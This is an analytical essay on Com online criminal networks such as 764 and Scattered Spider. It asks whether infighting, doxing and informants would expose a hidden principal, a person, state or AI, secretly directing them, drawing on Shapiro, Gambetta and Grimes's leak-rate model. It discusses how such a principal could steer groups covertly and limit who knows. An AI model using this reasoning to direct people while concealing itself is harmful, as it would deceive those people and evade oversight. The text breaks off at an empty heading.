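# Infighting, doxing and informants in Com networks, and whether they would expose a hidden principal

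## What the Com is and what it would take to direct it in secret

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose set of overlapping online groups whose members hack companies, steal cryptocurrency, commit violence for hire and extort children. Most are teenagers or young adults, and most write in English. They meet on platforms that other people their age use, such as Discord, Telegram and Roblox, and know one another mainly by their online handles. They often turn on one another, publishing each other's addresses, sending armed police to each other's homes and passing information to investigators.

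A leak that ruins every member of a Com group may still contain nothing about a person, a state or an AI system that was directing the group from outside. Even if members are bad at keeping secrets, they would not necessarily reveal that somebody else was running their group.

In public warnings in July 2025, the FBI divided the Com into three subsets: Hacker Com, In Real Life (IRL) Com and Extortion Com. Members of Hacker Com break into company networks, deploy ransomware and take over other people's phone numbers to receive the security codes for their accounts, which is called SIM swapping. Scattered Spider, a hacking group that CyberScoop holds responsible for attacks on more than 100 businesses since 2022, belongs to this subset. According to the FBI, standing in Hacker Com depends on skill and account balances. Members share their screens to show off what they have stolen, and other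 members often then steal it from them.

IRL Com grew out of quarrels among SIM swappers and has become a market for violence. The FBI reports that its groups post price lists for assaults, robberies and shootings, and advertise for people willing to carry them out. Extortion Com mainly exploits children, typically girls, by threatening them until they comply with demands. Members can move between the three. Someone may start in IRL Com, learn hacking from friends, and spend the proceeds in Extortion Com.

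Every figure for the size of the Com is rough because nobody has a membership list. The FBI estimates that thousands of people identify as current or recent members. In March 2025 the UK's National Crime Agency also estimated "thousands of users" in Britain and other western countries, but its figure included victims as well as offenders. It said that known reports in the UK had risen six-fold between 2022 and 2024. CyberScoop's *Internet infamy drives The Com's crime sprees* reported in June 2025 that the security firm Unit 221B estimates that hundreds of people, or maybe a few thousand, commit the most violent crimes, out of a much larger population.

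The FBI had opened 250 investigations tied to the network 764 by May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *The online predator next door* (2026) puts the figure at more than 500 by September 2026. These figures count cases, so the doubling may reflect police attention as much as growth. None of the figures gives the size of a single group. That gap matters because one group could more plausibly be directed in secret than the whole Com.

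The sources agree more on age. The FBI gives a typical range of 11 to 25. *Beyond the Headlines*, a post on researcher Marc-André Argentino's blog, covers 194 publicly reported arrests in more than two dozen countries between 2020 and 2025. It reports an average age of 20.4 and a youngest suspect of 11. Com members overall are probably younger than that average, because courts often seal minors' cases and the post has incomplete information on 65 of the 194 arrests. The National Crime Agency describes offenders as mostly teenage boys. NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says most perpetrators in 764, the Com's best-known child-exploitation network, are under 25 and many are under 18.

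### 764, and why its name turns up everywhere

Bradley Cadenhead founded 764 at the age of 15 and named it after the ZIP code of his home town in Texas. He had belonged to CVLT (pronounced "cult"), an earlier extortion group, and, according to his defence lawyer, to Greggy Cult before that. Argentino and Smith (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network*, put the founding in 2020, while other accounts say 2021. The group's early rules included a ban on sharing child abuse material. Court records show that Cadenhead dropped that restraint as he tried to copy Greggy Cult, whose cruelty had already drawn press coverage. Police arrested him in 2021, and former members later formed several "splinter groups", the Com's term for groups that break away from an older one or replace it.

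Cadenhead also said that he had a co-founder, a friend from Minecraft. Nobody has identified the friend, according to California Insider's *What to Know About the ‘764’ Online Predator Network*, which relays a research institute's account. This is weak evidence, because the outlet is a weak source and the story rests on Cadenhead's word. If it is true, a founder of the most notorious group in the Com remains publicly unidentified.

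764 is one group, or by now one family of groups, within the Com. Argentino and Smith compare the Com to the National Hockey League and 764 to the Montreal Canadiens, the team with the most championships, and complain that court records regularly use 764's name for the whole Com. Some of those records refer to a "764 network" or a "764 enterprise". The press and officials do much the same. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the FBI about more than 250 investigations tied to "764" and then extended its inquiry to "perpetrators using similar tactics". The US Department of Justice's October 2026 press release, *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026), uses the name for a worldwide network led by Prasan Nepal. Argentino and Smith list Nepal as one of two men who allegedly led 764 after Cadenhead's arrest.

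The confusion has causes besides carelessness. According to Argentino and Smith, police have arrested more members of 764 than of any other Com group, so courts and reporters are likely to encounter its name first. Hundreds of imitators have copied its look. In *764 and The Com*, an explainer for the research organisation CNA, Daviess (2026) adds that members and small cells mostly work independently and adopt the brand and tactics of groups they admire. A defendant may therefore call himself 764 without having spoken to anyone who ran it.

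"Someone is directing 764" could mean that someone steers one private chat of a few people, or steers thousands of people who share a label. Proof of the first would be very weak evidence for the second.

### Terms

Some words need fixing before the argument can start. The examples are invented except where a source is named.

- Doxing is publishing someone's real name, address or other identifying details without consent. A member who loses an argument posts his rival's home address in a public channel.
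- Swatting is making a false emergency report so that armed police go to someone's address. A caller invents a hostage-taking at the house of a member who owes him money.
- An informant is a member or associate who secretly passes information to police. A moderator goes on chatting as before and sends a detective screenshots every Friday.
- An undercover agent is an officer posing as a member. The leader of Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network with ties to the Com, allegedly sent a poisons handbook to an FBI agent who had infiltrated it, as Argentino and Smith recount from court records.
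- A cooperating defendant is an accused person who gives investigators information or testimony, usually in the hope of a lighter sentence. An arrested SIM swapper unlocks his phone and explains who used which handle.
- A hidden principal is a person, organisation, state or AI that directs a group while most or all of its members do not know it. An intelligence service picks a group's targets, and the members believe that their own leader picks them.
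- An intermediary is a person or account that passes on a principal's instructions, so that members never deal with the principal directly. The leader in the last example is one, if he gets his list of targets from the service.

An anonymous leader is different from a hidden principal. Daviess notes that some Com networks have leaders who come and go and whom nobody can name. Their members know which handle gives the orders, but not who is behind it. A hidden principal could use this, because one more person concealing their identity attracts no notice where everyone does so. If an officer of a foreign service posed as a nineteen-year-old administrator, the members would know him as a leader, and the service behind him would be the hidden principal.

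### Four things a leak can reveal

A leak from inside a group can show what the group did, who a member is, that someone outside directs the group, or who that outsider is. People tend to use "exposed" for all four, and most of the disagreement about hidden principals seems to me to come from that ambiguity.

Each of the four also needs its own evidence. A chat log is enough to show what a group did. Tying a handle to a person takes further evidence, such as a payment record or a careless photograph, and often succeeds only in part. Help Net Security's *Europol goes after The Com's ransomware and extortion networks* (2026) reported that in the first year of Project Compass, a Europol operation against the Com across 28 countries, police made 30 arrests and fully or partly identified 179 perpetrators. Evidence of outside direction lies in whatever passes between the principal and the intermediary.

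Suppose twenty teenagers run a chat called the Flamingo Club and plant plastic flamingos on lawns around their town at night. A member with the handle Heron proposes the streets and sends a gift card to whoever posts the best photograph. Heron gets the cards and the list of streets from the owner of a garden centre, who sells flamingos and wants people to talk about them. The two speak only by phone. Then two members quarrel, and the loser posts the entire chat with everybody's real name, including Heron's.

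The town now knows what the club did and who belonged to it, but not that the garden centre was involved. Nothing in the chat looks missing, because Heron comes across as a keen ringleader with some pocket money. The town would find out about the garden centre only if somebody asked where the gift cards came from or Heron talked. But if Heron had dealt with an unsigned email account instead of a voice on the phone, even a full confession would reveal only that someone had been paying.

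Any of the twenty members can reveal what the club did, but only Heron can reveal the arrangement. If the club grew to two hundred, the chat would be much more likely to leak, but still only one person would know about the garden centre. The number of disloyal members in a group is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a principal behind it, which depends on how many people know of the principal and how likely each of them is to talk or to leave records that others can find.

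The owner might also have joined the chat under a handle. The leak would then have revealed his name along with the others, but not his role, because readers would have taken him for another member who liked flamingos.

### What directing a group could mean

Directing a group here means getting its members to do things they would not otherwise have chosen to do, or would have done to someone else. Influence alone is not enough. Many Com groups borrow from the Order of Nine Angles, a body of satanist and fascist ideas, but Daviess points out that it has no leader and no formal members. It can therefore shape what people do without anyone directing them.

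The Com as a whole has no obvious central point from which someone could direct it. *Beyond the Headlines* describes it as decentralised and without formal leadership. The summary of CREST's *Youth radicalisation and harm in online networks*, which reports on two expert roundtables held by a British security research centre, calls the groups both "highly organised" and decentralised. Both can be true if particular groups are organised internally but mostly not coordinated with each other. A principal would then have to work group by group, although Argentino and Smith mention that some members run several groups at once, and whoever controlled such a person would reach all of those groups.

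The simplest method is to give orders. Some groups have leaders who expect obedience, and the FBI says that leaders in IRL Com may swat a member, or the member's family, for refusing a demand. A principal could recruit such a leader as an intermediary or become one under a false identity. This would give the principal close control over what happens and when, but it would require regular instructions, which somebody might save.

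Paying for acts requires less of everyone involved. Where groups post prices, a stranger with money can buy an act like any other customer. The members who take a job know that somebody paid for it, but they need not know that the same buyer paid for earlier jobs. Payment leaves a trail, often in cryptocurrency, and someone who follows it may find the buyer even if no member betrays him.

The least visible method would be to reward some acts with status. Argentino describes "clout" as the currency of the Com. It earns members respect, loyalty and entry to the inner groups, which are small private chats that admit only people whom a larger group's leaders have vetted. Applicants commonly have to produce evidence of a crime. Someone who controls admission, or whose praise others want, can therefore make one kind of act more common without ordering it or paying for it. In a leaked chat this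 would look much like ordinary enthusiasm. The method is imprecise, though, because a principal who only gives praise can hardly count on a particular act against a particular target on a given day.

The FBI and Argentino document members using orders, payment and status on one another. We infer from how these work that an outsider could use them in secret.

Research on the Com has mostly addressed questions other than whether leaks would expose a hidden principal. Argentino's dataset covers arrests, victims and ages. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, summarises US federal cases, and the CREST roundtables worked on a definition, on why people join and on how groups hold together. None of this work directly tests whether leaks would expose a principal. A study that does may exist, but without one the answer must be inferred from what leaks and prosecutions have revealed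 so far and from comparable groups whose sponsors were exposed. This evidence is biased, because a principal who stayed hidden leaves the same public record as no principal at all. The known cases can therefore show how exposure happens, but not how often it fails.

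## The case that these networks cannot keep a secret

Allison Nixon, the chief research officer of Unit 221B, has built her career on identifying members of the Com, and she thinks their extortion groups are too quarrelsome to run a disciplined operation. She said so in February 2026 when advising companies facing the Com group Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters. Its members phone a company's employees, pretend to be from the IT department to get their login details, use those to steal data, and threaten to publish it. While doing this, they also harass the company's executives and swat their homes.

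Unit 221B's *Harassment, Scare Tactics, & Why Victims Should Never Pay ShinyHunters* describes groups whose members pick fights with one another that lead to lying, betrayal and sabotage. Frequent drug use makes them more erratic. Their outbursts endanger both the extortion and their own security, so the groups rarely grow into professional organisations. The post says members "aren't able" to stay focused on a successful ransom, but the version Krebs on Security (2026) quoted on the day the post appeared says they "often aren't able" to. The milder wording is easier to defend, because Krebs on Security also reports that some victims seem to be paying.

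Nixon's advice is meant to persuade victims not to pay, and the case for refusing is stronger if the extortionists are unreliable. Unit 221B also offers its services to such victims. She may still be right, but her evidence comes from the cases that reach her.

She compares Com groups with the older Russian ransomware groups, which typically encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. Those groups protect a "brand name", because the next victim will pay only if it expects to get what it pays for. Com groups mostly ask for money in return for a promise to delete stolen data, and nobody can check whether they keep it. Unit 221B has yet to see a Com guide that discusses how to be credible to a victim. One guide, written for extorting girls, recommends making small talk, saying the word "trust" repeatedly, and answering "Because I will hurt you" if the victim asks why she should trust her extorter.

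The contrast bears on secrecy because a group that depends on its reputation has more reason to control what its members say and do than one that does not. However, the contrast rests on Nixon's judgement, and it concerns honesty towards victims, which is not the same as loyalty to colleagues. Another possible reason for Russian discipline is that Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a ransomware operator who stays there seldom meets a prosecutor offering a shorter sentence in exchange for names.

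### Why members would talk

Boasting is the best-supported cause of this indiscipline. At a conference in June 2025, Nixon said that Com members commit crimes mainly for notoriety among their peers, who admire them more the more harm they can do, according to CyberScoop. Members can only be admired for crimes their peers hear about, so they have to publish evidence against themselves. Court exhibits show some members doing this. They include photographs of cash and jewellery in the indictment of Peter Stokes, an alleged member of Scattered Spider.

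However, nobody has measured how many members boast, and Nixon's cases probably overrepresent those who do. In Zero Day's *Tracking Peter Stokes and The Com*, a 2026 interview, she says she often first notices people when they post a death threat against her, so she is less likely to notice quiet members who never threaten researchers.

The use of compromising material is harder to document. Whoever admits an applicant to an inner group often holds evidence of the crime that got him in. Members could therefore ruin one another, and in a group full of feuds some of them presumably will. This is an inference from the admission rules, with no data on how often members use what they hold. The evidence could also discourage leaks, because two people who can each send the other to prison both have a reason to keep quiet, at least while both stay calm. The argument therefore favours leaks only if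 Nixon is right about their tempers.

Rough data indicate that members are young. Unit 221B gives an age range of 14 to 26, which is close to the FBI's. The claim that members disregard later punishment is Nixon's professional judgement. She told Zero Day that a penalty two years away "means literally nothing to them", and she attributed this more to drug abuse and mental illness than to youth.

Her point about light sentences is also a judgement, and she gives no sentencing figures. She says that a hacking case against a young member usually ends in some probation and no jail, and that everyone in the Com knows it. She says the FBI may visit a juvenile or search his house but leaves any arrest to state and local police. CyberScoop also reports her claim that gangs deliberately recruit children because the law treats them more gently.

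Impatience and leniency enter the same calculation. Someone who boasts gets status now and risks a penalty later. Let *B* be the value of the status, *p* the chance that the boast leads to punishment, *P* the size of the penalty, *t* the delay in years, and *δ* the weight a person gives to next year compared with this one. Boasting then pays whenever

*B* > *p* × *δ*^*t* × *P*

Either impatience or a light penalty could be enough on its own to make someone post the photograph. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the status is worth 10, the penalty is 100, the chance of being punished is one in five and the delay is two years. A patient person with a *δ* of 0.9 discounts the expected penalty to 16.2, so he keeps quiet. Someone with a *δ* of 0.3 discounts it to 1.8, so he posts. If probation cuts the penalty to 20, even the patient person discounts the expected penalty to 3.24, and he posts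 too.

The same calculation shows how the behaviour might change. In 2025 Nixon called recent crackdowns very effective and said that groups calm down once they see consequences. In the 2026 interview she asks why arrests and seized devices so often fail to stop people. Both can be true if only quick and painful penalties work, which is roughly what she suggests. In that case, members should become more discreet as courts get tougher. She also observes that defendants receive the evidence against them and so learn how investigators found them. A member who is punished lightly may therefore return no more afraid than before, but with better security habits.

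### Shapiro's trade-off between secrecy and control

Nixon's account depends on what Com members are like. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro starts from the leader's position, and the leader has a problem even with better recruits. Economists would call any such leader a "principal", whether or not the members know of him, but calling him a "leader" here avoids confusion with a hidden principal.

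The trade-off begins with delegation, because a leader cannot plan every attack, raise all the money and do all the recruiting himself. The operatives he hands work to usually want something slightly different from what he wants. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) gives three reasons. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Operatives in hiding see less of the political effect of what they do. And isolation leads small cells to value action for its own sake.

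To get what he wants, the leader has to instruct his operatives, check what they did and punish those who disobeyed. The more he controls them in this way, the more he exposes himself, because police can find the instructions and records, and punishment makes enemies.

Some militant groups have compromised their security by keeping records to control their members. In 2007 coalition forces in Iraq captured 109 documents from the successor of al-Qaeda in Iraq, including lists of fighters, salaries and equipment. Anyone who took money from the group had to sign for it twice. One memo told local leaders to send in weekly reports and, because of the security risk, to keep no information themselves. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) recount how French police seized papers of the Basque group ETA at a chair factory in 1986 and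 used them for a series of raids. The next year the police caught one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organisation.

Shapiro also puts the trade-off into a formal model, which the Flamingo Club can illustrate. Every night the garden-centre owner has a street in mind, and members who hear nothing from him plant their flamingos in the middle of town. Each street by which they miss costs him something. He can phone Heron and correct them, but the call may give the plan away, which lowers the chance that the night succeeds. If the members do exactly as he asks, he should phone only when his street lies further from the middle of town than

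*f* × (*l* − *h*) / (*β* × *l*)

Here *l* is the chance of success without a call, *h* is the chance with one, *f* is how bad a failed night is, and *β* is how bad it is to miss by one street. If the chance of success is 80% without a call and 60% with one, and a failed night is as bad as missing by ten streets, the answer is 2.5 streets. If he cared half as much about the exact street, the answer would be five streets, and he would phone less often.

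Disobedient members make each phone call less useful to the owner, who still runs the risk of making it. Suppose members always plant three streets nearer to the pub than he asks. He learns this and names a street three further away, and they learn to discount that too. In the model, exact instructions end up conveying nothing, and only vague ones such as "the north side tonight" remain believable.

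Punishment could restore obedience if the leader dared to use it. David Ervine, once a bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that an admiral need not fear being shot by a sailor coming off watch, a fear that Ervine's own leader did have.

The evidence for the theory is decent but comes from terrorist groups. Shapiro and Siegel read ninety memoirs by participants. Fifty-seven describe serious trouble between leaders and operatives, and twenty-five mention monitoring that put the group's security at risk. Shapiro and Siegel expect the second number to be too low, because memoirists tend to leave out dull details such as paperwork. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) reports Shapiro's conclusion that the burdens of secrecy normally keep such groups from operating effectively, with the exception of al-Qaeda before 2001, when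 it was secure in Afghanistan.

Marone (2014), in a review of the book, points to another exception, the Provisional IRA, which reorganised itself into cells between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the group had introduced new organisational methods and that such innovations are rare. Marone asks whether they are rare, and so whether the trade-off between security and control is as rigid as Shapiro thinks.

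### A group that recruits for recklessness

In a *Foreign Affairs* article that Boing Boing (2013) excerpted, Shapiro describes the typical terrorist recruit as a resentful young man who dislikes orders and wants to make a name for himself immediately. Terrorist leaders tolerate these traits because they need people who are willing to be violent. Much of the Com admires the same traits, so what a careful leader wants should differ especially sharply from what his members want.

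A leader who wants his members to break into one particular company and tell nobody has to explain the target, stop them from attacking others that look like more fun, and keep them from posting the results. He has to send messages to do each of these, and any recipient can screenshot them. If he punishes somebody, that person may dox or swat him in return. If he leaves the members alone, he is safer but has little control over what they do.

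Shapiro notes that leaders who let cells choose their own targets need not face a painful trade-off, unless the cells pick something that turns the public against them. In the model, such a leader has a very low *β* and almost never needs to phone. Someone who wanted more mayhem could pay or praise members for what they already enjoy. The theory therefore gives better grounds for doubting that there is a hidden principal who wants particular acts than for doubting that there is one who wants disorder in general.

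On this view, if members cannot protect even themselves, they could hardly protect a principal, because they have more reason to guard their own freedom than anyone else's. A member who knew that a foreign intelligence service was behind his group would also be tempted to reveal it, since it would be the best boast in the Com.

This goes beyond anything Nixon claims. Her argument is about how competent and reliable the members are, and an incompetent person can still be unwittingly useful to someone else. She comes closest to addressing the question in CyberScoop's report, where she describes the Com as a "bottom-up social phenomenon". That describes how the Com grew and doesn't rule out that an outsider later took over part of it.

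The inference also assumes that the people who leak know the secret. In the Flamingo Club only Heron did, so the inference holds there only if Heron is as careless as the rest. A principal who recruits from the Com will probably get someone that careless, but he might not. Unit 221B also describes members who evaded arrest, formed deep bonds and now belong to tight-knit groups at the top of the Com. It expects extortionists to hide their ties to the Com if those ties become a liability, which suggests that some of them can be discreet when they have a reason to be.

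Even a true boast might do little to expose a hidden principal. Unit 221B describes the group's public posts as ranging from unfounded to outlandish, so few readers would believe a member who announced that he worked for a foreign government.

If the inference still holds, it implies that a principal careful enough to stay hidden would see what these people are like and recruit somebody else. Hidden principals would then be rare in the Com because its reputation deters them, and those who came anyway would tend to be the careless ones, whom a leak is most likely to expose.

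Unreliable members deter an outsider less than it seems, because leaders do not always want the best people. Shapiro and Siegel show that a leader with few operatives may benefit from giving some jobs to those he knows are worse, because his best operative works harder if the next job might really go to someone else. An outsider might also accept unreliable members because they are cheap, or because he does not mind if the police arrest them. He would be deterred if their arrest could lead the police to him, which depends on what they know.

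## The case that a small inner group can

How much police can learn from an arrested member depends on how much his group let him know, and in some 764 chats that depended on his rank. *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding*, another post on Marc-André Argentino's blog, analyses leaked archives of three such chats, Inferno, Maniac 6 Cell 4 and Tophet. It concludes that the way 764 works makes the network "highly resistant to external disruption and internal betrayal", which is nearly the opposite of Nixon's account of the Com's extortion groups.

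### Ranks, quotas and decoys

Recruits to Maniac 6 Cell 4 ranked below veterans, who had already produced violent or exploitative material. Above the veterans was a council that decided on recruitment and promotions, and above the council was the cell's owner. Recruits rose by committing crimes and recording them, and a list in the chat set quotas for arson, graffiti, throwing bricks and cruelty to animals. Veterans could expect an invitation to Inferno, a more exclusive chat where the leaders reprimanded members whose material fell short.

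The crimes served as a test of commitment. Members of the inner chats believed that police officers and journalists could not get in because they would refuse to commit the crimes. The leaders also talked about setting up fake Inferno groups to mislead police and researchers. The leader known as Trippy announced that he would hand 764 over "for good" to two members he trusted, Skin and Neo.

If this reading is right, Nixon could be correct that most members can't keep a secret, but that would hardly affect whether a hidden principal was exposed, because those members wouldn't know any important secrets.

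Argentino could read these chats only because someone with access copied them and the copies reached a researcher, which is an obvious problem for this argument. Requiring recruits to commit crimes may keep out people who refuse, but it doesn't stop someone from committing them and leaking anyway. The vetting also wasn't always careful. One member wrote that joining 764 took a year, but the owner of Maniac 6 Cell 4 promised a recruit immediate entry to Inferno for killing a cat.

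The decoys make the archive harder to interpret. If the leaders ran fake Inferno groups, the leaked Inferno chat could be one of them, and the post calls it one of the "core fake private private inferno channels". If the chat is real, the archive shows that the leaders discussed decoys, but not that a decoy fooled anybody.

Trippy did not think the entrance test was enough. He warned the others that "content don't equal loyalty" and advised them to keep a circle of people they fully trusted. The post presents this as a sign of discipline, but he also seems to be admitting that someone willing to hurt an animal for status has shown only that he wants status. Police later arrested Trippy, whose real name is Prasan Nepal, and Neo, one of his two chosen successors.

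All of this concerns the exposure of members and their crimes. *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding* reports no sign of an outside director, but the archive would look the same if a director existed and only Trippy knew. Trippy did write, "I don't do anything without terror council permission," which raises the question of who stood above him. The post does not identify this council. It was most likely a committee of senior members, since Maniac 6 Cell 4 had such a committee.

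Trippy also described a front man in No Lives Matter, an allied group that concentrates on offline violence. *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics*, also on Argentino's blog, quotes him as saying that a member called Corpse revived the group and "let Jokke be the face of it". If that is true, someone in the Com did run a group through a front man. But Trippy knew about it and wrote it down where a researcher later found it. Corpse was also a handle that other insiders knew, so this arrangement was much less secret than a hidden principal would be.

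### Evidence of a crime as a hostage

Suppose Heron, the ringleader of the Flamingo Club, admits new members only after they send him a video of themselves stealing a garden gnome. He can then threaten to expose them, and they can do the same to him if he sends each of them a video of his own theft.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta compares such evidence to a hostage in "Information as hostage", a chapter of *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will talk. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, so that each can ruin the other.

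They tested this on 186 students in Bologna. Two players decided separately whether to join a venture or stay out and take €4.50. If both joined, a random draw decided which of them held the proceeds. He could share, which gave each player €6.50, or run off with €8.50 and leave his partner €1 worse off. Players who expected each other to run off did better by staying out, because an even chance of winning €8.50 or losing €1 averages only €3.75.

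Students who chose to run off at least three times in the first eight rounds were labelled "hawks". In one version of the later rounds, a hawk could show his label to his partner, who could then pay 50 cents to fine him €4. Running off earned €2 more than sharing, so it was unprofitable if the partner was willing to impose the fine. Gambetta and Przepiorka report that the students saw the advantage of making themselves vulnerable and used it to cooperate. The experiment was mainly meant to show that the mechanism can work, and it does show this for students playing for small sums, but it is weaker evidence of how well the mechanism works among criminals.

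Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) offers some evidence from criminals too. It quotes research on two groups, one of them a clan of the Camorra, the Naples mafia. Members who had discussed violence together were more likely to cooperate, and this predicted cooperation better than kinship did. The boss of the Camorra clan made every man in a firing squad fire at least one shot, which made each of them "a hostage" to the others. But men who work well together may still talk once arrested, and *Criminals bond over violent acts*, an article in the magazine of the RCMP, the Canadian police force, notes that trust is scarce even among mafia members who have sworn an oath.

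Gambetta and Przepiorka give two conditions for the bond to hold. The authorities must be likely to punish a crime once somebody reports it and unlikely to discover it on their own. The Com does badly on the second condition, because members publicise their crimes to gain status and the police are looking for them. Once detectives have a member's videos, his friends can no longer threaten to hand them over. He may also benefit from offering the detectives evidence against his friends. Shared guilt can therefore keep two members quiet during a quarrel but stop working once the police seize a phone.

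The condition about punishment probably holds better for adults than for minors. If a fifteen-year-old expects probation, as Nixon says, a video of his crime gives others little hold over him. The same video would give them much more hold over an adult whom prosecutors could charge with running a child-exploitation enterprise, because he could face a life sentence.

Keeping such material is also risky. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) models a leader who holds compromising information about a subordinate. Both can be better off because the subordinate now reports honestly, but the information might leak simply because it exists. Any recording that binds a member to 764 could also be used as evidence at his trial.

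The bond in 764 seems mostly to tie recruits to their leaders, since recruits give their leaders evidence and need not get any in return. Heron's collection of gnome videos makes the members afraid of Heron but gives Heron no reason to protect the owner of the garden centre. Even perfect loyalty inside a group would be a poor guide to whether its leader is loyal to a hidden principal outside it.

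### Counting the people who know

The argument for a small inner group can be put into numbers. Let *k* be the number of people who know of the principal, and suppose that each of them leaks at a rate of *p* a year. The chance that one person stays silent for *t* years is *e*^(−*pt*). If the leaks are independent, the chance that all *k* people stay silent is the product of their individual chances, so the chance of at least one leak is

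1 − *e*^(−*kpt*)

A leak is anything that gives the principal away, such as a boast, a careless message or a confession to the police.

This example uses a period of two years and a leak rate of 0.2, which means that any one person has about an 18% chance of leaking in a given year. Many leaks will have no effect, because nobody notices them or they look like one more story made up by a teenager. The last column shows the result if people notice and believe only one leak in four.

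| People who know | Chance of a leak | Chance of a leak that people notice and believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 86% | 39% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99% |

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often people in the Com leak a secret of this kind, or how often others believe them.

As in the Flamingo Club, the size of the whole group makes no difference as long as members outside the inner group have no evidence. The risk of a leak grows with time, and one person who knows a secret for ten years is as likely to leak it as five people who know it for two. It is therefore much easier for a small inner group to keep a secret temporarily than permanently.

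Much of the disagreement between Nixon and Argentino is about *p* for the few people at the top. If they are as erratic as the members Nixon describes, *p* might be 1, and a single person would have an 86% chance of leaking within two years. If Trippy's trusted circle was as reliable as he hoped, *p* might be 0.02, and even five people would have only an 18% chance. The archive and the arrests suggest that such circles leak more than their leaders think, but this evidence concerns secrets that many people shared.

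### Grimes's leak rate

The best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that scientists could not be hiding a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three secrets that had come out:

- PRISM, the surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed. With 30,000 people and six years, Grimes got a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year.
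- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. With 6,700 people and 25 years, the rate was again about 4 in a million.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. With 500 people and six years, it was about 245 in a million.

He calculated these rates by assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or about 1,250 for ten, with no more than a 5% risk of exposure.

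Grimes's formula gives nearly the same answers as the one above when leaks are rare. It gives lower answers when they are common, because it caps the whole group's rate at one leak a year. For five people with a *p* of 0.2, it gives 74% over two years instead of 86%. The choice of formula matters far less than the choice of *p*. If a Com group's inner circle of five leaked at Grimes's rates, the chance of their giving away the secret within two years would be between 0.004% and 0.25%.

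That would be a mistake. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the rates rest on three examples and that the number of people in each is guesswork. The figure for PRISM counts the NSA's entire staff, but Robbins thinks the number who took part could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 30, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.4% a year, a thousand times higher. None of the examples is a group of ten or twenty people, the size that matters here.

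Robbins also found a mistake in the calculus, which made the cumulative chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The mistake does not affect cases where the number of conspirators stays constant, so his main results stand.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more damaging objection that a leak is often not enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed parts of the surveillance. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun, whom Grimes credits with exposing the Tuskegee study, tried several times before he succeeded. Grimes therefore measured how long it took for someone to talk and be believed,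 but treated the result as the rate at which people talk. Hagen is defending conspiracy theories against a general dismissal and is too generous to some of them, but this objection does not depend on those theories.

The philosopher M Dentith also objected, in an argument Hagen discusses, that the people who exposed the three secrets worked for the institutions involved but had not taken part in the conspiracies. They seem to have acted mainly from conscience. A leader in the Com who gave away a principal would more likely do it out of spite, to show off or to get a shorter sentence, and Grimes's cases don't show how often that happens.

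Grimes's sample also leaves out every secret that was never exposed, which would make his rates too high, while counting whole institutions makes them too low. He acknowledges both problems and argues that his cautious assumptions more than make up for the missing cases. That may be true for a large institution, but it doesn't give a rate for three friends with a private chat. He comes close to this section's argument when he writes that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know, not because each of them is unusually good at keeping quiet.

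### One phone, many people

Grimes (2021) says in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* that the model treats leaks as independent events. The formula above also requires independence, which is a poor assumption for people who share a chat.

One seized phone can expose everybody whose messages are on it. At least four members appear in more than one of the three chats in *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding*, and the account "ven" appears in all three. A single device could therefore expose several chats that outsiders took for separate groups, and identify even people who had never written anything careless.

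This can make a leak less likely than the formula implies. Suppose five people know of a principal, none of them would ever talk, and the only evidence is in one archive. The five then share a single risk of exposure. If the archive is exposed at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance over two years is 33%, while the formula would count five separate risks and give 86%.

More often, a shared record probably adds to the danger, because police can find it even if nobody talks. Suppose the leader's phone contains evidence of the principal and police seize it at a rate of 0.3 a year. If only the leader knows, the chance of exposure over two years rises from 33% to 63%. If five people know, it rises from 86% to 93%. Seizure adds most to the risk of the smallest groups because their risk was lowest to begin with, so the formula understates the principal's risk most where its estimate is lowest.

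It can also be hard to say who counts towards *k*. If a member of the Flamingo Club photographs one of Heron's gift cards, and the card has the garden centre's name on it, his phone contains evidence about the centre's owner. He has never heard of the owner and so cannot betray them, but a detective who looks through his pictures might identify the owner.

Leaks also cause further leaks. A member who learns that the police have his friend's phone may decide to talk first, and two accounts that agree are easier to believe than one. After the first arrest, leaks can therefore become both more frequent and more likely to be believed, so a group might go years without a leak and then lose all its secrets in a week.

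### Whether anyone is in command

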